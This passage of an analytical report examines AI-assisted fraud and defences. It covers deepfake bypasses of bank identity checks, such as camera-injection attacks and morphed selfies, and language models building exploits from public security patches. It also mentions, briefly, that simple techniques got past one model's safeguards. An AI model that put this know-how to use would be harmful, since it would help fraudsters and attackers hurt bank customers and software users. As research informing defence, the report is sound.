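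Supporters reply that the duty covers a narrow class of images, and that leaving a fake online usually does far more damage than removing a lawful nude by mistake. Chiu said of images that have already spread, "You can't unring the bell." This is a good reason to remove images before investigating, but not to deny an appeal to uploaders, such as adult performers who lose income or journalists whose evidence disappears. Congress could add appeals and penalties for knowingly false requests without lengthening the 48 hours. Another bill on reporting deepfakes for removal cleared a Senate committee in June 2026, although, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, a few senators had raised free-speech concerns.

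A different objection to banning the tools is that many general image editors can produce a fake nude. Minnesota passed such a ban in 2026, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick condemns the apps and Grok's behaviour but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The EU ban is narrower. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it covers systems sold for this purpose or without reasonable safety measures, so a company with a general editor can comply by adding safeguards.

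Regulators then have to find out whether the safeguards work. Many undressing sites ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph consented. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist, to avoid violating anyone's privacy. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. But a site's operator could claim that the site would have refused a picture of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process pictures, or making it legal for testers to use photographs donated by volunteers.

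## Forged documents and faces in remote identity checks

Many banks open accounts for people they never meet. The applicant photographs an identity document, takes a selfie, and may have a working account soon afterwards. Someone who can forge these pictures can open an account in another person's name and use it to receive stolen money. Central banks faced a similar problem decades earlier, when office machines became good enough to copy banknotes.

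### Colour copiers and banknotes

In the mid-1980s, colour copiers and scanners connected to computers let people with no training in printing make passable counterfeit banknotes. The US Treasury responded by redesigning the notes and adding security features, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

Central banks later tried to stop machines from copying banknotes. The Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000) records that on 8 May 2000 the heads of the G10 central banks authorised work on a system to deter counterfeiting with personal computers. GCN (2004), a magazine on government technology, reported that the system first appeared in October 2003 in the image editor Adobe Photoshop CS, which blocked users from opening pictures of banknotes. The central banks gave the code away. By March 2004 several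 leading hardware and software makers had adopted the system voluntarily, according to the Bank for International Settlements (2004). Business Recorder reported that the European Central Bank wanted an EU law to make it compulsory.

The central banks took about three and a half years to get from authorisation to first product, but they started late. Counted from the mid-1980s, the response delay R is about +18 years. The mid-1980s may be too early a starting point, because in 1995 digital equipment still accounted for less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States. Counted from 1995, R is about +8 years.

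The software did not stop people from printing money at home. The National Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006) reports that 54% of counterfeits in the United States in 2005, and nearly 35% worldwide, were made digitally. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reports that nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in fake notes recovered in the United States in one later year came from inkjet and laser printers. One woman washed the ink off $5 notes and printed $50 and $100 notes on the genuine paper.

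But these shares do not measure total counterfeiting, which seems to have stayed small. GAO, the US government's audit office, put detected counterfeits at $208.7 million in fiscal 1994, less than a thousandth of the currency in circulation. The National Academies later estimated five counterfeits per million notes. The two figures cannot prove a decline because they measure different things, but cheap printers clearly did not make counterfeits common. The National Academies credit the new designs, public education and policing together, so it is unclear how much the software contributed.

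A bank that opens accounts remotely sees only a picture of the customer's identity document. It can't feel the document or tilt it to the light, as a cashier can with a banknote, so it loses much of the protection the issuer built in. Identity documents also come in far more designs than banknotes, and forgers can use open-weight image models that no manufacturer controls.

### How a remote check works

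Laws against money laundering require banks to find out who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". A thorough remote check goes roughly as follows:

1. The applicant photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence. Software reads the details and looks for signs of tampering.
2. The applicant takes a selfie or records a short video.
3. Software compares the face in the selfie with the face on the document.
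4. Spoofing detection tries to establish that a live person is in front of the camera.
5. The bank compares the applicant's details with databases.
6. An employee looks at doubtful cases.

Not every bank does all of these checks, or does them equally well. An applicant may submit an image of a document that doesn't exist, or a real document that belongs to somebody else. The face in the selfie may be fake. The details may also form what fraud investigators call a synthetic identity, a mix of real and invented information, such as a genuine identity number with a made-up name.

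Step 3 tests only whether the two faces match. Software usually compares faces in much the same way as voiceprints, by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between the lists. This makes it possible for a blend of two faces to match both. Suppose two unrelated people have a similarity of 0, which means that their lists, drawn as arrows of equal length, are at right angles. An arrow exactly halfway between them has a similarity to each of

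cos 45° = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

If the bank accepts any score above 0.6, the blended photograph passes as either person. This is only a rough explanation of why the trick can work, because blending two photographs does not put the numbers exactly halfway and each supplier has its own scale.

### Pictures held up to the camera and pictures fed into the data

A fraudster can present a false face by holding a printed photograph or a screen up to the camera. The camera records the paper or screen along with the face, so spoofing detection can check for reflections, edges or a lack of depth.

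In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's signal with a prepared picture or video. No paper or screen is in front of the lens, so a detector that checks for one will find nothing. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes programs that imitate a camera and others that imitate the phone or computer sending the recording. Some criminals inject genuine footage stolen from the victim, which even a perfect deepfake detector would miss because none of it is synthetic.

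To stop injection, a bank has to check where the data came from as well as what it shows. This is difficult because the data comes from the applicant's own phone or computer, which a criminal may control.

A bank can also ask the applicant to do something unpredictable during a live video. This stops someone from using a prerecorded video, but it may not stop software that changes a face as its user moves. In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers may use AI-generated video in real-time chats, according to Benda of the American Bankers Association.

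### OnlyFake and the $15 passport

On 5 February 2024 the news site 404 Media exposed OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents for $15. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* describes how its reporter ordered a California driving licence with a name, address and signature of his choice. The picture showed the card lying on a carpet, as if someone had photographed it at home. The reporter used another picture from the site to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Fortune (2024) reported that the site's owner boasted the forgeries could also fool PayPal and Airbnb.

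OnlyFake soon went offline. Its creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York on 26 February 2026. The site sold documents from about 2021 to 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. It offered licences for all 50 states and passports for about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000 documents. In June a judge sentenced Nazarenko to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

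Prosecutors counted at least 10,000 fakes, which would have brought in $150,000 at the advertised price of $15 each. But Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the site. That would be 80,000 documents at the same price, and more if many customers got bulk discounts. Either the site sold far more than 10,000 fakes or he charged some customers much more than $15.

AI played a smaller part than the site's advertising suggested. Joseph Cox, the reporter who had earlier used a cloned voice to get into his own Lloyds account, interviewed Nazarenko after his release. Nazarenko started by editing passports by hand, and a single good one could take a week. He then made templates, and later a website that filled in the customer's details automatically. He added generative AI only once it had become mainstream (Cox, 2026, *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*). Ordinary automation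 may therefore have saved him the most labour.

OnlyFake is hard to date for the same reason. If the 2021 version was good enough to fool a bank, the service was available two to three years before anyone publicly demonstrated it, and L, the time defenders had, is negative. If the pictures became convincing only after Nazarenko added AI, the gap is shorter, but either way the public did not learn of the service before its customers did. February 2024 is the latest reasonable availability date.

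The trade in forged identity documents continued after OnlyFake closed. Cox reports that North Korean IT workers with false identities used OnlyFake, that competitors copied it, and that the FBI shut down some of those competitors. General image generators released since the spring of 2025 can produce legible text, which also helps people forge receipts or identity cards without a specialist service. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud* cites an *MIT Technology Review* investigation that found tools for beating identity checks on sale in about two dozen Telegram channels. Some sellers named the banks their tools were supposed to fool.

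### Accounts opened with altered selfies

The best-documented bank case is from the Netherlands, where a man opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names. The bank asked applicants for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that he used images of his own face altered to match the documents. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies to the supposed landlord.

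The scheme failed because one application combined a woman's document with a selfie showing a man's face. Brightside says a human reviewer noticed this after the software had accepted the match. The man told the court he knew nothing about deepfakes and had only taken pictures of himself for a job making AI videos for TikTok. The court convicted him in June 2026 and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Van Dijke's *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (2026), a report for the Dutch broadcaster RTL, puts the number of accounts at nearly 50.

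Prosecutors asked for only €6,240 in compensation for ABN AMRO, about €136 per account, which probably covers little beyond some of the bank's own costs. According to Brightside, investigators connected the accounts to criminals who phoned people, posed as bank employees and persuaded them to move their money. Such losses appear in the statistics as phone scams, although the criminals also needed a forged selfie.

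Police in Hong Kong arrested eight people in April 2025 over a similar scheme. According to iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, the group had used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, and about 30 succeeded. That success rate of about 68% is alarming, but it does not measure how often such checks fail in general, because it comes from one gang that had presumably learned which checks it could pass.

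iProov argues that its kind of check would have caught the Dutch selfies, because it tests whether a face is real and present. That is plausible but untested. Brightside, which sells staff training, points out that public reports don't establish how the man submitted the pictures. If ABN AMRO's system let applicants upload a file, a live check might have stopped him. If he injected the pictures into a live check, the bank would also have needed a way to detect that.

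### The Treasury's alert and the new standards

On 13 November 2024 the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, sent banks an alert about deepfakes. Since 2023, banks had reported more suspected deepfakes to FinCEN, often in identity documents (FinCEN, 2024). Criminals had opened accounts with documents that banks suspected were AI-generated, and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. FinCEN did not give the number of reports in the alert.

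It says banks often found the fakes by rechecking the documents from when the account was opened, which means the first check had missed them. A reverse image search sometimes matched the customer's photograph to an online gallery of AI-generated faces. In other cases the account showed unusual activity after it opened, such as paying out money as soon as it came in, or at the same times as several similar accounts.

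FinCEN recommended live audio or video checks and logins that require more than a password. It conceded that criminals might generate convincing replies during a live check, but thought the replies could contain inconsistencies. Its advice to look for odd behaviour will probably stay useful for longer, because a criminal with a better fake picture still has to move the money out quickly.

The alert came nine months after the exposure of OnlyFake. It contained advice for banks, a reminder of their duty to report suspicious activity, and a request to put a particular code in reports of deepfake fraud, which should make later cases easier to count. It did not require a new identity check, so its date does not count as a defence date.

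US federal identity guidelines followed in 2025 with a new version, NIST SP 800-63-4. According to Brightside, it makes detecting injection attacks an objective for checks that must provide a higher level of assurance. Brightside also says that European testing standards now define how to measure resistance to such attacks. Counted from February 2024, the US guidelines have an R of roughly one to two years. A bank's own R depends on when it installs the protection. In July 2026 Benda was still asking policymakers for better standards for remote identity checks, so the banks evidently did not consider the matter settled.

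Standard tests matter because a bank cannot easily judge a supplier's claims. FinCEN mentions a programme in which the US Department of Homeland Security independently tests whether commercial products can recognise fake documents, match selfies and detect a live person. The useful results are the share of fakes a product accepts and the share of genuine customers it turns away.

### What banks changed

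In March and April 2025 the trade newspaper American Banker surveyed 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes as a result. Another 47% were preparing for such attacks, and 20% had no formal plan, according to the newspaper's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. Among national banks, 47% had changed their processes.

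The research firm Datos Insights surveyed 73 financial institutions in the first quarter of 2025, and 77% of them called deepfakes a moderate or high threat to their application processes. Perhaps a third had a defence of some kind by then, a year after OnlyFake became public, mostly in response to an attack they had already suffered. The answers cover cloned voices and other impersonation as well as forged selfies, and the published figures do not show what the banks changed. An executive could have reported a change whether the bank had bought a new detector or only rewritten its staff guidance, and an answer of "preparing" is even vaguer.

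Benda says that banks increasingly combine several defences, including document analysis, information about the device, spoofing and injection detection, confirmation through a separate channel, and human review. He argues that effective defence depends on several independent signals, and the word "independent" is important. If separate checks stop shares d₁, d₂ and d₃ of the fakes, and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets through is

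(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)

If three checks each stop 80% of fakes and fail independently, 0.8% of fakes get through. But one injected video might fool the face match, the spoofing detection and a hurried employee. If all three fail on the same fakes, 20% get through, the same as with one check. Calling a phone number the bank already has on file adds more protection than running another program on the same picture, though the bank may have no such number for a new applicant.

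### How much fraud there is

Most figures on this fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. CyberSec24 cites a finding by one of them, Entrust, that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. Detections can rise because criminals make more attempts, the detector improves, or the company gets more customers. Brightside cites suppliers' claims that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts, and warns that the suppliers' methods are not comparable.

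Companies also use the word "deepfake" for different things, such as a blended photograph, a face swapped live or stolen genuine footage. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that the identity-checking company Persona and the University at Buffalo published a taxonomy in September 2026 to give the industry common terms for selfie fraud. If suppliers adopt it, their numbers may become easier to compare.

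Estimates of losses are no firmer. American Banker cites a projection by the consulting firm Deloitte that fraud using generative AI in the United States would grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Deloitte's figure for 2023, when the tools were worse, is almost 14 times the FBI's incomplete count of AI-related losses for 2025. None of these figures isolates the losses from accounts that criminals opened with forged pictures.

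### Checking with the issuer

Better image generators weaken every check of a document's appearance, but not checks against something only the issuer can produce. Some passports and identity cards contain a chip with the holder's details and the issuer's digital signature, which a phone can read. A forger would need the issuer's secret key to produce that signature, and an image generator can't supply it. A bank can also ask the issuer whether its records contain a document with that name and number.

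These two checks stop different frauds. The table shows what should happen if each works as intended and the bank accepts no substitute.

| What the fraudster has | Lookup of name and number | Reading the chip |
|---|---|---|
| A generated document for an invented person | stops it | stops it |
| A generated document with a real person's details | does not stop it | stops it |
| A copy of a real document, as in Amsterdam | does not stop it | stops it |
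| A stolen document with a chip | stops it only after someone reports the theft | does not stop it |

A lookup would have confirmed the Amsterdam victims' details, because their documents were genuine. A chip check would have required the physical documents, and the man had mostly collected copies. It would also have made those copies much less valuable, since a passport scan sent to someone posing as a landlord is worth stealing mainly because banks and other companies accept scans. If the physical document is stolen, however, the bank still has to establish that the applicant is its owner, so it again relies on a selfie.

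Digital credentials extend the same idea. A mobile driving licence is a signed licence stored on a phone, and a digital identity wallet is an app that can hold several such credentials. Benda asks policymakers to support them, along with government services that confirm a person's identity without revealing more than necessary. He presents these as a long-term solution, so they do not yet have a defence date for the American banks he represents. Digital credentials would also move some of the risk to the issuer. A criminal who persuades a licensing office to put a licence in someone else's name on his phone would have a credential that banks would trust.

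People without a suitable document or phone cannot pass such checks. Others would fail because a government record has their old name or a clerical error. A bank that serves these customers needs another way to identify them, and criminals will try to use it too. FinCEN warns of applicants with forged documents who claim repeated technical problems during a live check and ask to use a different method. If that other method is uploading a photograph of the document, the chip provides very little protection. Sending the customer to a branch is safer, because an employee can hold the document and look at the person, but some customers live far from a branch and some banks have none.

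## Exploiting known software flaws before users install the fix

A software company that fixes a security flaw has to send the fix to everyone who uses the program, including criminals who want to know what was wrong, whereas a bank can improve its identity checks without telling anyone how.

### How a fix informs attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is a program or input that makes use of it, and a patch is the change that removes it. A typical case goes as follows:

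1. A researcher finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the software's maker. She often sets a disclosure deadline, a date on which she will publish the details whether or not a patch exists.
2. The maker's programmers write the patch. If the program is open source, like the Firefox browser, the change usually appears in a public code archive straight away.
3. The maker ships the patch in a new release, days or weeks later.
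4. Users install the release. Some do so the same day, others after months or never.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and users installing it. It starts at step 2 for Firefox and at step 3 for Windows, whose source code is secret. During the gap, an attacker can compare the old version with the new one to find roughly where the flaw is. Working out how to exploit it has traditionally taken an expert days or weeks more. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

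They also cite WannaCry, the malware that struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch. WannaCry relied on an exploit that someone had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published, so the interval is poor evidence of how long attackers need to work out an exploit from a patch. It is better evidence of how slowly defenders install patches, since more than 200,000 computers still lacked this one after two months.

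To avoid helping attackers, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). It also describes security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). This works only as long as attackers have trouble finding the few security fixes among all the other changes.

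### Automation from 2008 to 2025

In 2008 David Brumley and three colleagues published *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their software compared the patched and unpatched versions of five Microsoft programs and, within minutes, found an input that triggered the flaw in each old version. Such an input may only crash the program, without letting an attacker break in. The researchers suggested encrypting patches and releasing the key once everyone had downloaded them, but no major software maker seems to have adopted the idea.

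Meanwhile, criminals got easier access to exploits that experts had written. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits for security testers, appeared in 2003. From 2010, criminals could rent a toolkit called Blackhole for about $1,500 a year. Its customers needed little skill, but someone still had to write each exploit by hand.

In August 2016, DARPA held a contest in which seven computers found flaws in unfamiliar programs, attacked each other and repaired their own software without human help. The winner, Mayhem, came from a company that Brumley co-founded. The organisers wrote the programs for the contest and ran them on a stripped-down operating system, so the machines were not tested on software as large or complex as a web browser.

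In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave an agent running on GPT-4 15 known vulnerabilities, most of them in websites and other open-source software. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had their public descriptions, at about $8.80 each, but only 7% without the descriptions. The sample was small, and the agent could search the web, where exploits for many of the flaws were already available. Still, the drop from 87% to 7% indicates that attackers gain a lot from a published description.

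DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the roughly 70 inserted flaws and correctly patched 43, at an average of $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't inserted. The contest rewarded finding and repairing flaws. Entrants had to trigger a flaw to prove it existed, but they didn't have to take control of anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks.

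### The 2026 tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues gave six Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then giving only to selected defenders, triggered the flaw in 14 cases and built a working exploit in 8. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. The next best model, Opus 4.8, built two exploits. The patches were public for a median of 19 days before release.

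This test left out several difficulties an attacker would face. The researchers gave the model each security fix separately, with a severity rating, so it didn't have to pick the fix out from ordinary changes. The model also attacked the JavaScript engine separately from the rest of the browser, where further barriers stand between the engine and the user's files.

In the Windows test, the models had only the compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It turned eight into full chains, sequences of steps that give a user with few rights complete control of the machine. The eight chains cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and no other model produced one. All 21 flaws could help only an attacker who can already run a program on the victim's computer. Anthropic had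 turned off its models' safeguards. Neither test covered finding victims, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator without special expertise can turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Their own figures are higher, at 12 hours for Firefox and $15,700 for Windows, and specialists had built the test environment. The Windows results also matter to anyone deciding what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through at least one with the lowest rating.

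*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described a more realistic test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything public on the day of that version's release. It told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. The model had to recognise the security fixes, choose among them and build an attack that worked against the whole browser. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

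Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. The whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment, cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal would have to pay for similar preparation before each success cost close to $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. In the test, the model did not have to lure anyone to the page or escape notice afterwards.

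Epoch presented the work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and none of the companies hosting the model blocked it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but Epoch's experience also suggests that the safeguards are weak.

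Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so late August 2026 is a reasonable availability date. L, the time defenders had, is between four and five months if counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and 18 years if counted from Brumley's 2008 paper. The shorter figure is more useful because the 2008 method could not have attacked a modern browser. That figure is somewhat shorter than the six-to-seven-month lag Epoch AI measured on hacking benchmarks, so GLM-5.3 may be weaker than Mythos Preview but still strong enough for this job.

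The closed models have since improved. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and, in 948 cases, built working exploits that gave greater control of the machine (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)).

### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

Mandiant, now part of Google, has published averages since 2018. It takes flaws with known attacks and computes

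T = average of (date of first known exploitation − date of patch)

The average time to exploitation was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and 5 days for 2023. A reader's comment under *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) cites a newer Mandiant report that gives an average of −7 days. Rapid7, another security company, reports an average of three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

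The best-known figures on defenders come from the telecoms company Verizon. They cover flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has put on its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list because attackers are using them.

| Period | Attackers: average from patch to first known exploitation | Defenders: repair of flaws on CISA's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | no list yet |
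| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days | no list yet |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | no comparable figure |
| 2023 | 5 days | half repaired after about 55 days |
| 2024 | no figure here | median 32 days, 38% fully repaired |
| 2025 | −7 days | median 43 days, 26% fully repaired |
| July–September 2026 | 3 days (Rapid7, high-severity flaws) | no figure yet |

A few early attacks can pull the average time from patch to first exploitation below zero, even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 1, 2, 5 and 40 days after theirs. The average is −2.4 days, although quick patching would have stopped most of the attacks. The median, 2 days, better represents the typical case.

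Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, uses figures from the security company Checkmarx to compare a median time to first exploitation of 840 days in 2018 with less than two days now. Researchers have had eight years to notice slow attacks on the flaws of 2018, but a 2026 flaw that criminals first exploit in 2028 can't yet appear in the 2026 figure. Recent years therefore always look faster than they will once later attacks are counted. Mandiant's figure for roughly the same starting point is 63 days, less than a tenth of 840, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of flaws and dates. Forecasts that extend the trend to one minute by 2028 are of little use.

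All these figures also leave out the large majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. They still support a real acceleration, because Mandiant's average fell steeply across figures from the same company. AI cannot have caused most of that fall, which happened by 2023, before language models could write such exploits. Even in the third quarter of 2026, AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked (Townsend 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The true share may be higher, because attackers don't always reveal their tools.

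Exploitation of known software flaws before users install the fix is probably rising. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. According to Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google and Mandiant described a real attack framework in November that exploited patched flaws without human input.

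### How slowly defenders patch

Verizon's median of 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that organisations repaired. If they fully repaired only 26% of the flaws, a median for all of them could not be calculated yet, because fewer than half had a repair date. If the median does cover only repaired flaws, organisations had fully repaired only about 13% of the total within 43 days, half of the 26%.

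Comparing three days with 43 exaggerates the danger, however, because the three days run until the first attack on anybody, while the 43 days describe an ordinary organisation, which may not be among the first targets. A particular hospital needs to patch before attackers reach it, and many do not. Heaton reports Verizon's finding that about 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited vulnerability, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, adds that attackers keep using older flaws for which patches have long been available.

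### Disclosure deadlines and automatic updates

Deadlines for publishing flaws put pressure on software makers to fix them. Some makers used to leave reported flaws open for years. The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for such reports, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began in July 2014 with a 90-day deadline, which became a common standard. The deadlines seem to have sped up fixes. Project Zero reported that makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

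A disclosure deadline pushes vendors to release patches sooner, but it doesn't shorten the patch gap, the time users take to install them. In 2021, Project Zero therefore began waiting 30 days after a vendor released a patch on time before publishing technical details, so that users could install it. This delay helps less once an AI model can work out the details from the patch within two days.

Attackers may now need only a hint about a flaw to exploit it. Schneier quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch existed, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Open-source projects usually share such information privately among several groups of volunteers, and it spreads. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw.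 A product name reveals far less than a rough description of the flaw, but the practice is worth reviewing.

Automatic updates shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation. Microsoft began steering home users of Windows XP towards them in August 2004, and Chrome has updated itself silently since its release in September 2008. Companies often delay updates to test them first. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing company computers, normally takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines and doesn't force restarts until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows chains before any of those machines received the update.

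### CISA's binding deadlines

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch. A 2019 directive gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-connected systems. On 3 November 2021 CISA (2021) introduced its list of exploited vulnerabilities and a new directive. Agencies had two weeks to fix most flaws on the list, and six months for those with an identifying number from before 2021 (CISA's *BOD 22-01*). They had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

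Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found in 2024 that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. That suggests the directive had some effect, although agencies may differ from companies in other ways. But CISA lists a flaw only when it knows of attacks, so an agency that took the full two weeks to fix it was exposed for that long after attacks had begun.

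On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced both directives, partly because AI may leave less time between a patch and an attack. The new one asks four questions about each flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to repair it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least urgent repairs can wait for the next major upgrade (Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). An agency that can't patch in time may instead disable the system or take it off the internet.

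The US government's new deadlines for fixing software flaws take effect on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reported in June that officials "now" had three days to fix flaws, but agencies had 180 days to prepare. FedRAMP moved its own related rules forward from June 2027 to the same December date, with a grace period until March. These rules require cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

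Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be common and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them (CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). Private companies don't have to follow the directive.

### Weekly browser releases

Chrome switched from fortnightly to weekly security updates in August 2023. By June 2026 Mozilla had moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes are finished at random times and ship with the next release, the average wait is half the interval between releases. On that assumption, Chrome's change shortens the average wait by about 3.5 days and Firefox's by about ten. In practice a fix often waits longer, because browser makers try it in test versions first.

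All six Firefox versions that Epoch attacked came out on the weekly schedule. If a fix is equally likely to wait any length of time from zero to seven days, an attacker who needs two days will have an exploit before release for 71% of fixes, and one who needs half a day will have it for 93%. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them out of test versions sooner, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private would remove most of the time attackers have before release, but volunteers and testers could not examine them, and mistakes would be more likely to reach users.

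The table gives the response delay R in calendar months, counted from August 2026.

| Defence | In force | R |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates in Windows XP | August 2004 | −264 |
| Project Zero's 90-day deadline | July 2014 | −145 |
| CISA's two-week deadline | November 2021 | −57 |
| Chrome's weekly updates | August 2023 | −36 |
| Firefox's weekly updates | by June 2026 | −2 or earlier |
| CISA's three-day deadline | December 2026 | +4 |

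Unlike the defences against cloned voices, almost every defence here came early by this measure. But their designers had human attackers in mind. A two-week deadline for installing a patch was reasonable when attackers took weeks to exploit the flaw it fixed, but it gives little protection against an attacker who needs two days.

### When the update does the damage

Hurried patches can break the systems they are meant to protect. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but employees had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) uses the outage to explain why developers and their customers have to test patches.

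The example is imperfect because the update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognise new kinds of attack, not to repair a vulnerability. The company sent such files to all its customers at once to protect them quickly. If it had started with 1% of the computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files. But when a security patch is released in stages, the last customers to get it stay vulnerable for longest.

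A rough calculation shows when testing is worth the delay. Let b be the chance that a patch breaks something that testing would catch, B the cost of the breakage, h the daily chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw and A the cost of that attack. Testing for t days pays off if

b × B > h × t × A

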